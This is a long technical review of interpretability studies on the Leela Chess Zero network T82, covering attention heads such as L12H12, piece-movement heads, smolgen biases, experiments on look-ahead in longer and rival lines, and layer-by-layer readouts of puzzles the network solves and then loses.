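They also tested whether the head sends its information to the 2nd move's target when that is a different square from the 1st move's target. Zeroing this entry had an even smaller effect than zeroing the one for the 1st move's target. They conclude that the 1st move's target is probably the one that matters, including in the puzzles where the two coincide. The architecture supports this conclusion, because Leela uses the final vector at g6 to score the knight move and does not score Black's reply. But the direct evidence is a comparison between two weak effects in a group of puzzles where the head has little effect. L12H12 may instead specialise in captures, linking the square where pieces are exchanged to the square the attacker moves to next. In most of the puzzles, this would be indistinguishable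 from moving information from the 3rd move to the 1st.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* divides the puzzles more finely. It uses the same fine-tuned network and, for lines of three moves, the same puzzles, so it is not an independent replication. A three-digit label shows which moves land on the same square. In set 112, the first two moves share a target square and the 3rd lands elsewhere, as in the running example. In set 123, all three targets differ. In set 122, the opponent moves to a new square and the solver's reply, the 3rd move, lands there too.

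Patching L12H12 has its largest effect in set 112, where it lowers the log odds by 0.73, enough to take a move's probability from 50% to about 33%. No other head has as large an effect in any of the three-move sets. The effect of L12H12 is smaller in the other sets, and in set 111 two heads in layer 11 matter more. All three moves in set 111 land on the same square, so this makes sense if L12H12 mainly connects two different squares. The head also matters for later moves in some longer lines.

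Patching any single head has no strong effect on sets 122 and 123. But information at the 3rd move's target square influences the choice in puzzles where the first two targets differ. This information may travel through several heads that each contribute a little, or through heads that can replace one another. Patching one head at a time would miss either case.

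## Heads that follow the moves of one piece type

T82 has many attention heads in which a square reads mainly from the squares that one type of piece could reach from it. Jenner and colleagues call them piece-movement heads. They inspected attention patterns in random positions by eye and picked out 22 heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. These 78 heads make up about 22% of the network's 360 and are spread fairly evenly across its 15 layers.

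On an empty board, a rook on h4 could move to 14 squares, a bishop to 7 and a knight to 4. In a rook head, h4 therefore reads mostly from the h-file and the fourth rank. Jenner and colleagues found similar shapes when they fixed the square being read and varied the square doing the reading. This is expected because knights, bishops and rooks can reverse any move they make on an empty board. The shape of such a pattern therefore cannot show whether information runs forward or backward through a line of moves.

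Other Leela-style networks seem to have more of these heads. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), a post by the engine's developers, reports that most heads in the newer network BT4 match the moves of one piece type, including pawns and kings. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports the same for CF-240M, a chess transformer with 243 million parameters. None of these studies gives a rule for what counts as a match, so differences in labelling may partly explain the gap between a fifth and a majority.

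### Cutting the flow out of the landing square

If a rook is going to land on h4, the rook heads already connect h4 to the squares the rook would attack or defend from there. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network uses these connections to compute the move's consequences. They describe this as moving information "forward in time", from the square where a piece would land to the squares it would then affect.

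To test the idea, the researchers take the heads that match the piece making the 3rd move and set to zero the attention entries whose key is that move's target square. In the running example, only the rook's source square, d4, can still read from h4 through the 29 rook heads. This removes 63 of the 64 entries for h4 in each head, or 1,827 in total. The researchers list no heads for queens, kings or pawns, so the test as they describe it applies most directly to 3rd moves by a knight, bishop or rook.

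The ablation spares the link to d4 so that the network can still consider the rook move itself. If d4 could not read from h4, the network might fail to work out whether the rook should go to h4, and that failure would be mistaken for a failure to see what happens next. The ablation also doesn't affect the opposite entry, where h4 reads from d4, because its key is on d4. Information that a rook could arrive can therefore still reach h4.

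The test uses only puzzles whose principal variation is longer than three moves. When the line ends with the third move, the position is often easy to evaluate, and there may be no further consequences to work out. Most of the puzzles end there, but several thousand are longer. The running example that Jenner and colleagues use to explain the ablation would not qualify, because it ends in checkmate on the third move.

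In 60% of the longer puzzles, the ablation lowers the log odds of the correct 1st move by at least 1.5. The researchers ran two controls:

- They kept the same target square but cut the flow out of it in the heads for other piece types, such as the knight and bishop heads when the 3rd move is a rook move.
- They kept the matching heads but cut the flow out of a random square.

Both had little effect, so the damage depends on the combination of square and piece type, here h4 and the rook heads. The effect is smaller but still present in puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares.

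Zeroing one entry in L12H12 had an effect of this size in more than 10% of puzzles, compared with 60% here, but this does not show that forward flow matters more than backward flow. The L12H12 intervention removes a single number, while this one removes well over a thousand across the whole depth of the network, and the two were tested on different puzzles.

The random-square control is also fairly easy to pass. Most squares in a puzzle are empty or irrelevant, whereas the 3rd move's target may hold an enemy piece that the solver is about to capture. Cutting the flow out of that square stops the rook heads from carrying information about the piece to other squares, which could damage the network's representation of the current board. The other control partly answers this objection, since cutting the flow out of the same square in the knight and bishop heads does little harm. A stricter test,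 which Jenner and colleagues do not report, would cut the flow out of another occupied square or out of a different square to which the rook could sensibly move.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* marks the piece-movement heads on its maps of single-head patching effects, though a caption calls the knight heads "king" heads. The paper does not repeat the group ablation in its main results, so it neither confirms nor undermines the 60% figure.

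### How the network gets its geometry

T82's input supplies part of the geometry. For each square, 64 binary numbers mark the squares within one move of it. For h4, 25 of these numbers are ones: 14 for rook moves, 7 for bishop moves and 4 for knight moves. The encoding does not distinguish between these types of move, so the network must have learned to separate them during training.

Another source is smolgen, the correction that Leela adds to the match scores. According to the Leela Chess Zero developers, the dot product of a query and a key is good at comparing the contents of two squares but can be poor at accounting for their positions. Methods from language models often weaken the connection between distant tokens, which suits chess badly because a bishop on a1 can attack h8. The developers first added a learned number, the same for every board, to the match score for each pair of squares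 in each head. They estimated that the network then played as if it were 50% larger, with almost no loss of speed.

Smolgen replaced the fixed numbers with ones that depend on the position. The developers reasoned that distant squares should influence each other less when pawns block the board and more when the lines are open. With the sizes they give as an example, it works as follows:

1. A linear map reduces the vector at each square to 32 numbers, and the network joins the results into one list of 2,048.
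2. Another layer compresses this list to 256 numbers, which summarise the whole board.
3. For each head, a separate linear map turns the summary into 256 numbers specific to that head.
4. A matrix shared by the whole network expands these into 4,096 numbers, one for each pair of squares.

The head's result becomes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + B)V

where B is the 64-by-64 table that smolgen produces. The developers estimate that this made the network play as if it were another 50% larger, at a cost of 10% in speed.

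In the invented example with squares A, B and C, A's scaled match scores were 0, 2 and 0, which gave C a weight of 0.107. If smolgen adds 3 to the score for C, the scores become 0, 2 and 3, and the weights become about 0.04, 0.26 and 0.71. A now reads mostly from C, although neither square's query or key has changed.

Smolgen gives each square a second way to affect the others. The vector at h4 is part of the board summary, so it can change which squares g6 attends to even if g6 does not attend to h4. Zeroing attention entries does not remove this influence, so the ablation does not isolate h4 completely. The influence is indirect because it changes the routing of information without carrying h4's content to g6.

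Piece-movement heads also form in CF-240M, which uses learned vectors for each pair of squares instead of smolgen. The model adds these vectors to the queries, keys and values, and they are the same on every board. Monroe and Chalmers found that most of its heads follow one type of piece. The heads' patterns change little between positions, and a head keeps its pattern even when the piece it follows is no longer on the board. A link between h4 and h8 in a rook head is therefore not evidence that the network has considered a rook move to h4. The evidence connecting T82's heads to the continuation comes from the ablation.

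### Fixed geometry and the position on the board

Monroe and colleagues measured how much of this routing is fixed. Their networks use a geometric attention bias, which follows essentially the same steps as smolgen. They describe its last step as mixing templates, each a 64-by-64 table of biases. All boards and layers share the same templates, and the position determines how much of each template goes into each head. The two larger versions of Maia-3, a family of networks trained to predict human moves, have 128 templates.

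One illustration shows attention from a white rook's square, c1. The query-key scores are high for important pieces around the board, while the bias favours squares a rook's move away. Together, they direct attention from c1 to a pinned black knight on c5.

To check whether this division is general, Monroe and colleagues ran Maia-3 on 30,000 positions from online blitz games. For each head, they took each query square's row of scores, separately for the bias and the query-key part. They then calculated how similar these rows are between positions and between different squares in the same position.

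| Average correlation between rows | Geometric bias | Query-key scores |
|---|---|---|
| Same query square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different query squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The bias depends mostly on which square is attending. For g6 it is similar from one board position to the next, but the biases for g6 and h4 are almost unrelated. The query-key scores depend much more on the board position, and within a position they are highest for much the same squares whichever square is attending. Roughly, the query-key scores pick out the squares that matter in a position, and the bias determines which of them a given square is likely to attend to.

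The table's correlations ignore the size of the scores, so they do not show which part has more influence on the final weights. They are also averages over all heads, which could hide unusual ones. In T82, for example, the query-key part of L12H12 is enough to identify the 3rd move's target, which requires more than marking the same important squares for every query square. Maia-3 and T82 also learned from different games and for different purposes.

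A correlation of 0.770 is low enough that the position could still change the geometry. In one head of Leela-CF, the playing-strength version of the same design, the bias covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves late in the game. Monroe and colleagues conclude that the bias depends mostly on general features, such as the stage of the game, and less on the location of individual pieces. T82's smolgen terms also depend on the board, so a head labelled by eye as a rook head from a few random positions might behave differently in others.

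Some heads follow the current position more closely. BT4 has one in which each square reads from the opposing pieces that can move to it. In a similar head in layer 10, f6 mistakenly reads from a knight on d4, although a knight cannot move from d4 to f6. The two squares lie on the same diagonal. The Leela Chess Zero developers think f6 already holds the information that some black knight and some black bishop can reach it, and that the head then picks out every black knight or bishop that is a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away. If they are right, the head combines a rough geometric pattern with information from earlier layers. Monroe and Chalmers found heads of this general kind only in the second half of their networks, which fits that explanation.

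Some of the attention does not follow piece moves. In around half the heads in layer 12 of BT4, squares attend to b2, b4 and a3 for no obvious chess reason. The developers suggest that the network may use these squares to store information about the whole board and pass it on.

### Looking ahead or reading the board

A chess network has to compute which pieces attack which squares, whether or not it looks ahead, and heads that follow piece moves are well suited to computing this. Jenner and colleagues accept that their piece-movement heads probably serve many simpler functions too. This makes forward flow harder to establish than backward flow. The squares a rook would attack from h4 are a consequence of the 3rd move, but the network can compute most of them from the current board without following the line of play. It could also use the same connections in a rule of thumb about rooks and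 the files they control.

The ablation also does not show where the information goes. It cuts the flow from the 3rd move's target to nearly every square, which may include the 1st move's target if that lies on the same line. Some of the damage could then come from blocking backward flow. A closer counterpart to the L12H12 experiment would remove only the entry through which the 5th move's target reads from the 3rd's, but Jenner and colleagues do not report this.

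The evidence for backward flow is more specific, since it concerns one pair of squares that L12H12 links because of their roles in the continuation. Geometry may still contribute to the link, because g6 and h4 in the running example are a knight's move apart and an ordinary knight head would also connect them.

The argument that the ablation hides the consequences of the 3rd move also has a gap. Jenner and colleagues write that, in the running example, the ablation should prevent the network from "noticing" that the rook gives checkmate. But the ablation only stops other squares from reading h4. The network could still bring information about the king from h8 to h4 and work out the mate there. The large effect suggests that the network also needs information to travel outward from the landing square, perhaps to evaluate the replies and follow-up moves, but the experiment does not show how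 the network uses that information.

*When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, a small study of Maia-3, gives an example of the inward route. It examines a position in which a black knight on e4 can move to f2 and attack the white queen on d3 and the king on h1. In one head with a knight-shaped bias, the landing square f2 attends to the squares of both pieces. The bias contributes 3.05 to the score for the queen's square and 3.39 for the king's, while the query-key match contributes 0.62 and 1.45. The knight's square also gives 23.8% of its attention to f2, about 15 times an even share. This link corresponds to the one that Jenner and colleagues spared, and its strength here suggests that their choice was sensible.

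This head seems to help the network judge the knight moves available now, supporting some and suppressing others. *Fork around and find out part 2* reports that removing its output in 100 positions with a knight fork lowered the fork's logit by 2.94 on average, and that the fork stopped being the network's first choice in 62 of them. Removing any other head in the same layer changed the logit by at most 0.14. These results made the head appear to detect forks, but in *Fork around and find out part 3*, the same ablation changed the logit of pawn forks by only 0.10 and raised the logit of bad knight moves that attack nothing new by 0.78. The study covers only the smallest Maia-3 network, set to imitate strong players, and does not test the bias and the query-key match separately.

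This is a clear case of a movement-shaped head doing ordinary work on the current move, although it doesn't show how T82 uses its own knight heads. The shape also doesn't guarantee that a head does such work. The same post mentions another bias pattern in Maia-3 that looks just like bishop moves but is unrelated to where in the network bishop moves become readable.

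## Longer lines, rival lines and the other backward heads

Jenner and colleagues tested one backward path in T82, from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st's, and most of their puzzles end with the 3rd move. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz ran similar experiments on lines of five and seven moves and examined positions where the network gives two first moves similar probabilities. Cruz found that L12H12 also carries information about later moves, but mainly in lines where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. A few other heads seem to carry similar information in other kinds of line.

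### Labelling a line by its target squares

Cruz's labels, such as 112 for the running example (g6, g6, h4), extend to lines of any length. The first move gets the digit 1. Each later move gets the same digit as any earlier move to the same target square, or the next unused digit if no earlier move landed there.

Some invented continuations show how the labels grow. Suppose the rook's move to h4 did not give mate and the line continued for two more moves:

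| Label | Target squares | After the rook lands on h4 | Pattern of the last three moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11223 | g6, g6, h4, h4, h7 | Black captures the rook, and White moves to h7 | AAC |
| 11234 | g6, g6, h4, b2, h7 | Black moves to b2, and White moves to h7 | ABC |
| 11233 | g6, g6, h4, b2, b2 | Black moves to b2, and White captures there | ACC |

In the last column, different letters stand for different squares. AAC means the opponent captures the piece the solver just moved, and the solver's next move lands elsewhere. In ABC, all three moves land on different squares. In ACC, the opponent moves to a new square and the solver captures on it. A pattern can occur at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, and 11223 contains AAC twice, first as g6, g6, h4 and then as h4, h4, h7. An M before the label marks lines with a checkmate and an N marks the others, so the running example belongs to M112.

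The labels leave out source squares. Cruz split set 112 into subsets by how the source squares coincide with other squares in the line, and patching gave much the same results in each subset. This supports the earlier impression that T82 stores most of what it computes about a move on the target square.

Sorting the puzzles matters because an average over all of them hides large differences. For example, L12H12 stands out in set 112, but no single head does in sets 122 and 123.

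Cruz took the five-move lines from the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected. For seven-move lines, Cruz selected 2,200 new puzzles under looser conditions. The weak network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be easy to find. T82 had to give at least 50% to each of the first three moves, but Cruz lists no such requirement for the fifth or seventh. T82 may therefore be unable to find the final moves of some new puzzles, even when it reaches those positions. Cruz analysed only sets with at least 50 puzzles, which excludes many of the possible seven-move patterns.

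### The 5th and 7th moves

Cruz first patched one square at a time, as Jenner and colleagues had done. The target square of the 5th move affects the choice of the 1st move in most five-move sets. The effect is strong in 11223, moderate in 11234 and barely visible in 11233. In three-move lines, the effect of the 3rd move's target square follows the same order, and is largest in 112 and smallest in 122. The order for the 5th move also holds in lines that begin with 12 instead of 11.

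The effect of a future move thus seems to depend on the pattern it forms with the two moves before it, as well as on how far away it is. Cruz doesn't explain why the patterns rank in this order. One possible reason is that an AAC line, like the sacrifices in the three-move puzzles, depends heavily on what comes next. In an ACC line, the solver captures on whatever square the opponent has just entered, so the network may not need to work out that square much in advance. The effect is weak in ACC lines even though the opponent's move and the solver's capture share a target square. Patching that square can disturb information about both moves, yet it does less damage than patching a square that belongs only to the later move.

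For the 7th move, the order holds only partly. Among lines with the same first four moves, ACC still has the smallest effect, but AAC and ABC are about equal. All the effects are small. Cruz also trained probes on set 1123456 and found that accuracy falls with each move further ahead. For the 7th move, the probe does only slightly better than one trained on a network with random weights.

According to the published abstract, the network can process information "up to seven moves ahead". This count includes the move the network is about to play and treats each player's turn as a separate move, so the 7th move is the solver's fourth. Chess players would call the line four moves deep. The results for the 5th move are much firmer than those for the 7th, and Cruz places the 7th move near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

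In the three-move experiments, patching the squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Cruz found the same for the 4th move. When the 2nd or 4th move has a target square of its own, that square does not play a significant direct role in any set. Probes on set 12345 can still find the targets of both players' moves with high accuracy, generally best at layer 13, so the network represents the opponent's replies in some form even though patching does not detect any use of them. This fits the earlier explanation that patching misses a reply that is the same on both boards.

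The 4th move is harder to read with a probe than the 5th. This is odd if the network works through the line one move at a time, because the 5th move is the solver's answer to the 4th. Perhaps the solver's intended square is often the same whichever reply the opponent chooses. For instance, a rook may be heading for the back rank whatever Black does. Cruz suggests only that the network may represent the opponent's moves less directly or with less certainty.

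### L12H12 in longer lines

Cruz cut individual attention entries to find out which squares L12H12 connects in longer lines, as Jenner and colleagues had done for the entry linking the 3rd move's target to the 1st's. In set 11223, the head carries information from the 5th move's target directly to the 1st's, and also to the 3rd's. In the invented line above, it would carry information from h7 to both g6 and h4. L12H12 moves all this information at the same time, so it cannot also pass what h4 receives from h7 on to g6.

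Cruz hypothesizes that L12H12 responds strongly to the pattern AAC, less to ABC and not at all to ACC, wherever the pattern occurs in the line. If a line matches at more than one point, the later match often takes precedence. This would explain why the flow from the 3rd move to the 1st is weaker in 11223 than in other lines that begin with 112.

| Set | Pattern at moves 3 to 5 | Flow expected from the hypothesis | Flow found in L12H12 |
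|---|---|---|---|
| 11223 | AAC | Mainly from the 5th move | 5th to 1st and 5th to 3rd; weaker from 3rd to 1st |
| 12223 | AAC | From the 5th move | 5th to 3rd |
| 11234 | ABC | From the 3rd move, and some from the 5th | 3rd to 1st, and some from 5th to 1st |
| 11233 | ACC | From the 3rd move | 3rd to 1st |
| 12334 | AAC | Mainly from the 5th move | 3rd to 1st |
| 12344 | ACC | Some from the 3rd move | Neither 3rd to 1st nor from the 5th |

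The last two sets contradict the hypothesis. In 12334, the solver's 3rd move lands on a new square, the opponent captures there and the solver moves elsewhere. Moves 3 to 5 form AAC, so the 5th move should dominate, but the head mostly carries information from the 3rd move to the 1st. In 12344, the first three moves form ABC, so some information should flow from the 3rd move. Cruz finds none and writes that the head "seems to be doing something else entirely".

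Among the seven-move sets, L12H12 carries a little information from the 7th move's target to the 1st's in 1123334, 1111234 and 1123456. In most of the others, it mainly carries information from the 5th and 3rd moves to the 1st. But in lines that begin with 123, no information flows from the 3rd move to the 1st, and in sets 1112345 and 1234567, the head seems to link squares that Cruz could not identify.

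The hypothesis still summarises the results fairly well, and it includes a claim that three-move puzzles could not test. If the head responds to the same pattern at moves 1 to 3 and at moves 3 to 5, it does not depend on a rule for one particular turn. Earlier layers would have to mark the squares of a 5th move much like those of a 3rd, so that the same queries and keys could match them. But Cruz derived the hypothesis largely from the plots that support it, so a test on newly selected puzzles would be more convincing. "Strong" and "weak" also have no exact thresholds in the plots, so it is hard to say how many sets would count as failures.

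The longer lines do not settle whether L12H12 follows a line of play or specialises in captures, since every AAC pattern contains a capture on A. Set 12223 fits the capture reading quite well, because its exchange happens on the 3rd move's target square, which is where the head brings information about the 5th move. The reported flow does not go to the 1st move's target, although the network uses that square to score the move it is about to play. If the information affects the 1st move, some component in the last two layers has to pass it on. Set 12334 fits neither reading well, since its exchange also happens on the 3rd move's target, but the main flow is not from the 5th move.

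### Other heads that carry information backward

Patching whole heads led Cruz to four others with noticeable effects: L12H17, L13H3, L11H10 and L11H13.

L12H17 matters mainly in longer lines. In the cases Cruz examined, it carried information almost exclusively from the target square of the 3rd move to that of the 1st, as L12H12 did in the original experiments. It responds best to five-move lines that begin AAB and have their 4th and 5th moves on different squares, especially when the 5th move returns to the square of the 1st. With the squares from the running example, the moves could land on g6, g6, h4, b2 and g6, where White gives up the knight on g6, moves the rook to h4 and later captures the pawn on g6. Such a line is labelled 11231, and in lines of this kind the network relies more on L12H17 than on L12H12.

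In set 11231, the direction of flow is ambiguous. The 1st and 5th moves have the same target square, so the entry through which g6 reads from h4 links the 3rd move to both. That entry could carry information backward to the 1st move or forward to the 5th, and zeroing it removes both paths. The same ambiguity affects square patching in these lines, where the shared square has an especially large effect. Set 11234, which L12H17 also affects, is better evidence of backward flow because all the solver's moves have different targets.

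The description of L12H17 does not cover all of Cruz's own results. An appendix lists 11222 and 12223 as sets that respond strongly to L12H17 and hardly to L12H12. Neither fits the pattern given for L12H17, because the 4th and 5th moves in 11222 land on the same square and 12223 does not begin with AAB.

L13H3 also seems to carry information from the 3rd move to the 1st, but less of it. Its lines also begin AAB, and either the 3rd and 4th moves share a target (11223) or the 4th and 5th do (11233). If the descriptions of both heads are right, the main route for information about the 3rd move depends on where the 4th and 5th moves land. The network would then need some information about those later moves, or about features of the position that correlate with them, by the time these heads compute their attention patterns.

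The two heads in layer 11 are harder to interpret, and Cruz leaves their role open. Patching the output of L11H10 or L11H13 has a noticeable effect in set 111 and in some longer sets that begin with 111, such as 11111 and 11112. But when Cruz cut the links between the line's target squares, there was little effect. These results are compatible if the heads read from squares outside the line. In set 111, all three moves land on one square, and the outcome depends on which pieces attack and defend it. The heads might read from those pieces' squares, which need not be target squares.

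Cruz studied these heads only in T82. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* also analyzes the additional heads, but in the same network. It therefore remains open whether other Leela networks divide the work similarly.

### Checkmates and other endings

Cruz also divided the sets by whether the line ends in checkmate. Cutting the link from the 3rd move to the 1st in L12H12 does more damage in the checkmate set, M112, than in the non-checkmate set, N112. Among the five-move sets it affects most, the head also matters more in checkmate lines. L12H17 instead carries more information backward in lines without checkmate. From this, Cruz suggests that T82 has separate mechanisms for the two kinds of position.

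That is possible, but the larger effect in M112 does not require a mechanism specific to checkmate. When the 3rd move gives mate, it decides the game, and without that information little else favours sacrificing a knight. When the 3rd move only wins back some material, the 1st move may have other advantages that the network still detects. The same head could therefore carry the same kind of information in both cases and have different effects. This explains L12H17 less well, because its effect is larger when less depends on the 3rd move. The contrast between the two heads is therefore better evidence of a division of labour than either result alone.

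In some positions, the principal variation ends in mate but T82 gives another first move a higher probability. Cruz found that L12H12 still attends mainly to the squares of the mating line, so the head also does not simply track the move the network prefers.

### Two lines in one position

So far, each puzzle has had one line to find. To study how T82 handles rival lines, Cruz looked for positions with exactly two main branches, A and B, each three moves long.

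Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 met the conditions. T82 had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. In each branch, it then had to give at least 70% to one reply and at least 70% to one 3rd move. One branch had to be the puzzle's principal variation, and that line could not end in checkmate. The 1st and 3rd moves of both branches had to land on four different squares. The puzzle still had to be difficult for the weak network, and the opponent's reply easy for it.

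Cruz describes the two first moves as about equally good, but this is truer of the probabilities the network gives them than of their quality as chess moves. Lichess selects puzzles in which only one move keeps the advantage, so the other first move is usually a mistake. The probabilities aren't always close either, since Cruz reports a difference large enough to matter in about half to two thirds of the puzzles.

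For each puzzle, Cruz made an altered board on which both first moves are still legal but much less attractive. Patching the target of branch B's first move consistently raises the log odds of branch A's first move, and vice versa. Patching the target of B's third move often raises the odds of A's first move too. For example, if B's third move went to h4, patching h4 would make the network more likely to choose A.

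This is evidence that T82 uses information about both lines in the same forward pass. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to one. Suppose A has a probability of 50%, B has 40% and all other moves share 10%. If an intervention lowers only B's logit by 1, B falls to about 20% and A rises to 67%. The log odds of A go up by 0.70, although A's logit has not changed. Raw logits, unlike the log odds that Cruz reports, could distinguish this automatic effect from one in which information about B changes A's logit.

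In Cruz's single-line results, patching a square outside the line in the last layer often noticeably lowers the log odds of the correct move. That square is usually the target of the move T82 ranks highest on the altered board. Copying in its vector presumably raises the probability of that rival move, which lowers the probability of the correct one.

The samples are also small. Cruz shows results for four patterns, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, which together make up 267 of the 609 puzzles. Two of the samples are below the minimum of 50 that Cruz used for the single-line sets. The pattern with 71 puzzles is labeled 123425, where the first three digits describe one branch and the last three the other; both replies land on the same square. The effects vary in size between the four patterns and are largest in those to which L12H12 responds strongly.

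In these puzzles, L12H12 seems to treat the branches separately. Cutting its entries shows that information flows from the 3rd move to the 1st within each branch, with no significant flow from the 3rd move of one branch to the 1st move of the other. If T82 does compare the two lines, it probably does so outside this head. The final softmax would make the two 1st moves compete even without attention between the branches.

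The separation is less clean when both lines end in mate. Cruz searched the 4 million Lichess puzzles for 112 puzzles in which the network's top two moves both lead to mate, and found none. This is unsurprising, since the puzzles have one winning move, and it is little evidence of how rare such positions are in real games. Cruz therefore made some by hand. In one of them, L12H12 links g8 to f7 and c8 to d7, the 3rd and 1st targets of the two mating lines, but it also links the 3rd move of each line to the 1st move of the other. When the rook moves are made less attractive, T82 prefers the mating moves and the head attends to these squares much more strongly. A few handmade boards are not enough to tell whether this cross-attention helps the network compare the mates or only means that the head matches squares less precisely when there are several candidates.

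Cruz also found ten puzzles with a single line for the first two moves and a choice of two mates on the third. In the puzzle with the largest effects, both mating squares support the same first move through L12H12, although the head's contribution is fairly small. This resembles the look-ahead a player would want, since either mate is a reason to make the sacrifice.

Jenner described a related test to Filan in 2024. He and his colleagues set up a few puzzles with two possible first moves, both leading to much the same mate. The network still evaluated the position as winning when they intervened on one of the moves, but intervening on both lowered the evaluation by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Jenner compared this to a logical "or", in which either line is enough to win. Because the test uses the evaluation of the position, the result does not come from moves competing for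 probability, which is an advantage over Cruz's test.

It has a different weakness, because a probability of winning cannot rise above 100%. Suppose the log odds of winning are 6, and each mating line contributes 4. Removing one line lowers the probability from 99.8% to 88%, and removing both lowers it to 12%. The second drop is much larger, even though the contributions add up in log odds. Jenner described the work as something they "tried once". They never published it, partly because it was hard to find many suitable puzzles automatically.

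Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot determine whether T82 is planning or matching elaborate patterns. The recurrence of AAC at later turns shows some generality, but a learned pattern can also be general, and Cruz describes what L12H12 does as "pattern-matching". Cruz proposes testing the network on positions unlike those in its training data, or under slightly different rules of chess. The handmade double mates are a small step in this direction, and T82 sometimes chooses neither mate, even in relatively simple positions. In one such position, it plays another move while L12H12 still attends weakly to the squares of both mating lines.

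## When the information arrives and the network plays another move

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, so they could not tell whether information about the 3rd move also reaches the 1st move's square when the network plays something else. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found puzzles in which the right move leads partway through T82 but then falls behind. In many of these, L12H12 still carries information from the 3rd move's target square, and that information affects the output.

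In the first version of the paper, dated 29 August 2025, the researchers asked whether the network refines its choice smoothly from layer to layer. They mentioned L12H12 only as a possible reason for a rise in playing strength around layer 12. The latest version, from autumn 2026, is titled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* and adds the tests of L12H12, a proposed cause for the lost moves and a comparison with the training target.

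### Reading a move from every layer

The method adapts the "logit lens", a technique from research on language models. The researcher takes the vectors after some layer, skips the remaining layers and feeds the vectors straight to the output networks. This is harder in Leela because every layer rescales the residual stream. For the attention part of a layer, the update is

h′ = LayerNorm(αh + attention(h))

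where h is the vector at a square and α is a constant of about 2.34. The feed-forward part has the same form.

To read a move after layer 8, for example, Sandmann and colleagues run the network normally up to that layer. They then set the attention and feed-forward outputs of all later layers to zero but keep the normalisation steps. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, so with attention(h) = 0, αh gives the same result as h. This leaves a series of learned rescalings. They also leave out the constants that LayerNorm normally adds. Keeping these constants changes the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The unchanged output networks then turn the 64 vectors into move probabilities.

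This readout needs no training, which is an advantage because a decoder trained to predict the final output from a middle layer would tend to hide the disagreements the researchers wanted to study. But the readout also puts the later layers in a state that never occurs in normal play. A move that leads after layer 8 is therefore the one the output networks would rank highest given the vectors at that point, and we should not think of it as a decision the network made and later reversed.

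The readouts play recognisable chess. The researchers ran a tournament between them in which each always played its top move. The table gives some of the resulting Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength.

| Readout | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
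| Full network (layer 14) | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly in the early layers, changes little between layers 5 and 11, and then increases by more than 1,100 points in the last three layers. The readouts showed the same late rise when they played as bots on Lichess, where they faced only other bots. L12H12 is in the first of these three layers, which fits the idea that it delivers useful information there. However, layer 12 also has 23 other heads and a feed-forward part, and the largest gain comes from layer 14.

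### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the right first move is the top choice after some intermediate layer but not in the network's final output. In one example, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check and forcing mate. The network's final top choice is instead to retreat the queen to c8, which leaves Black behind by the equivalent of nearly five pawns, according to the chess engine Stockfish.

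| After layer | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| 14 (output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The capture already leads after layer 0, when three other queen captures also have high probabilities. This early lead may come from a simple preference for captures. A puzzle can count as forgotten even if the right move first led for reasons unrelated to the 3rd move, so the label alone is not evidence of look-ahead. The rise from 60% to 88% is more suggestive of look-ahead, since it happens in the layer that contains L12H12.

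The gap between the right move and the move the network plays also varies. In another forgotten puzzle, the network's final probabilities are 35.99% for the right queen sacrifice and 36.12% for the pawn move it plays instead. On average, the network still gives the right move a probability of 16.9%.

For the look-ahead tests, the researchers selected 8,648 forgotten puzzles from the Lichess collection. The weak network had to assign the first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply a probability above 70%. T82 also had to assign more than 50% to each of the solver's later moves once the line reached them, so it can finish these combinations even though it does not start them. A comparison set contains 23,601 puzzles that T82 solves.

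These experiments use the original T82, which also receives the seven previous board positions. The results on solved puzzles therefore show that the look-ahead findings do not depend on the fine-tuning that removed the history. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of various sizes, but they tested the heads only in T82.

### Cutting the route when the right move loses

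Patching the 3rd move's target square has an unusually large effect in forgotten puzzles, as it does in solved ones. To measure how often this happens, the researchers patched random squares in the same way. They treat look-ahead as present if patching the 3rd move's target lowers the log odds of the right move by a larger amount than 95% of the random patches do. Of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test, 85.9% meet this criterion, though random squares are again an easy baseline to beat.

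Sandmann and colleagues then zeroed the L12H12 entry that links the 3rd move's target square to the 1st's. This lowers the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles, as the original ablation did in solved ones. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, zeroing this entry has a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together. In the example, zeroing it reduces the probability of the capture on f1 from 5.8% to 1.0%, which lowers the log odds by 1.79.

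This drop shows that information reaches f1 through L12H12 and still supports the capture at the network's output. If the last two layers had erased its influence, cutting the entry would have made no difference. But the network ranks other moves above the capture with or without the entry. The change in log odds doesn't show this, since the same reduction could easily change the network's choice if a move started at 50%. Part of the reduction could also come from higher scores for rival moves. An effect on a losing move's probability is therefore evidence that the route works, but doesn't show that it determines which move the network plays.

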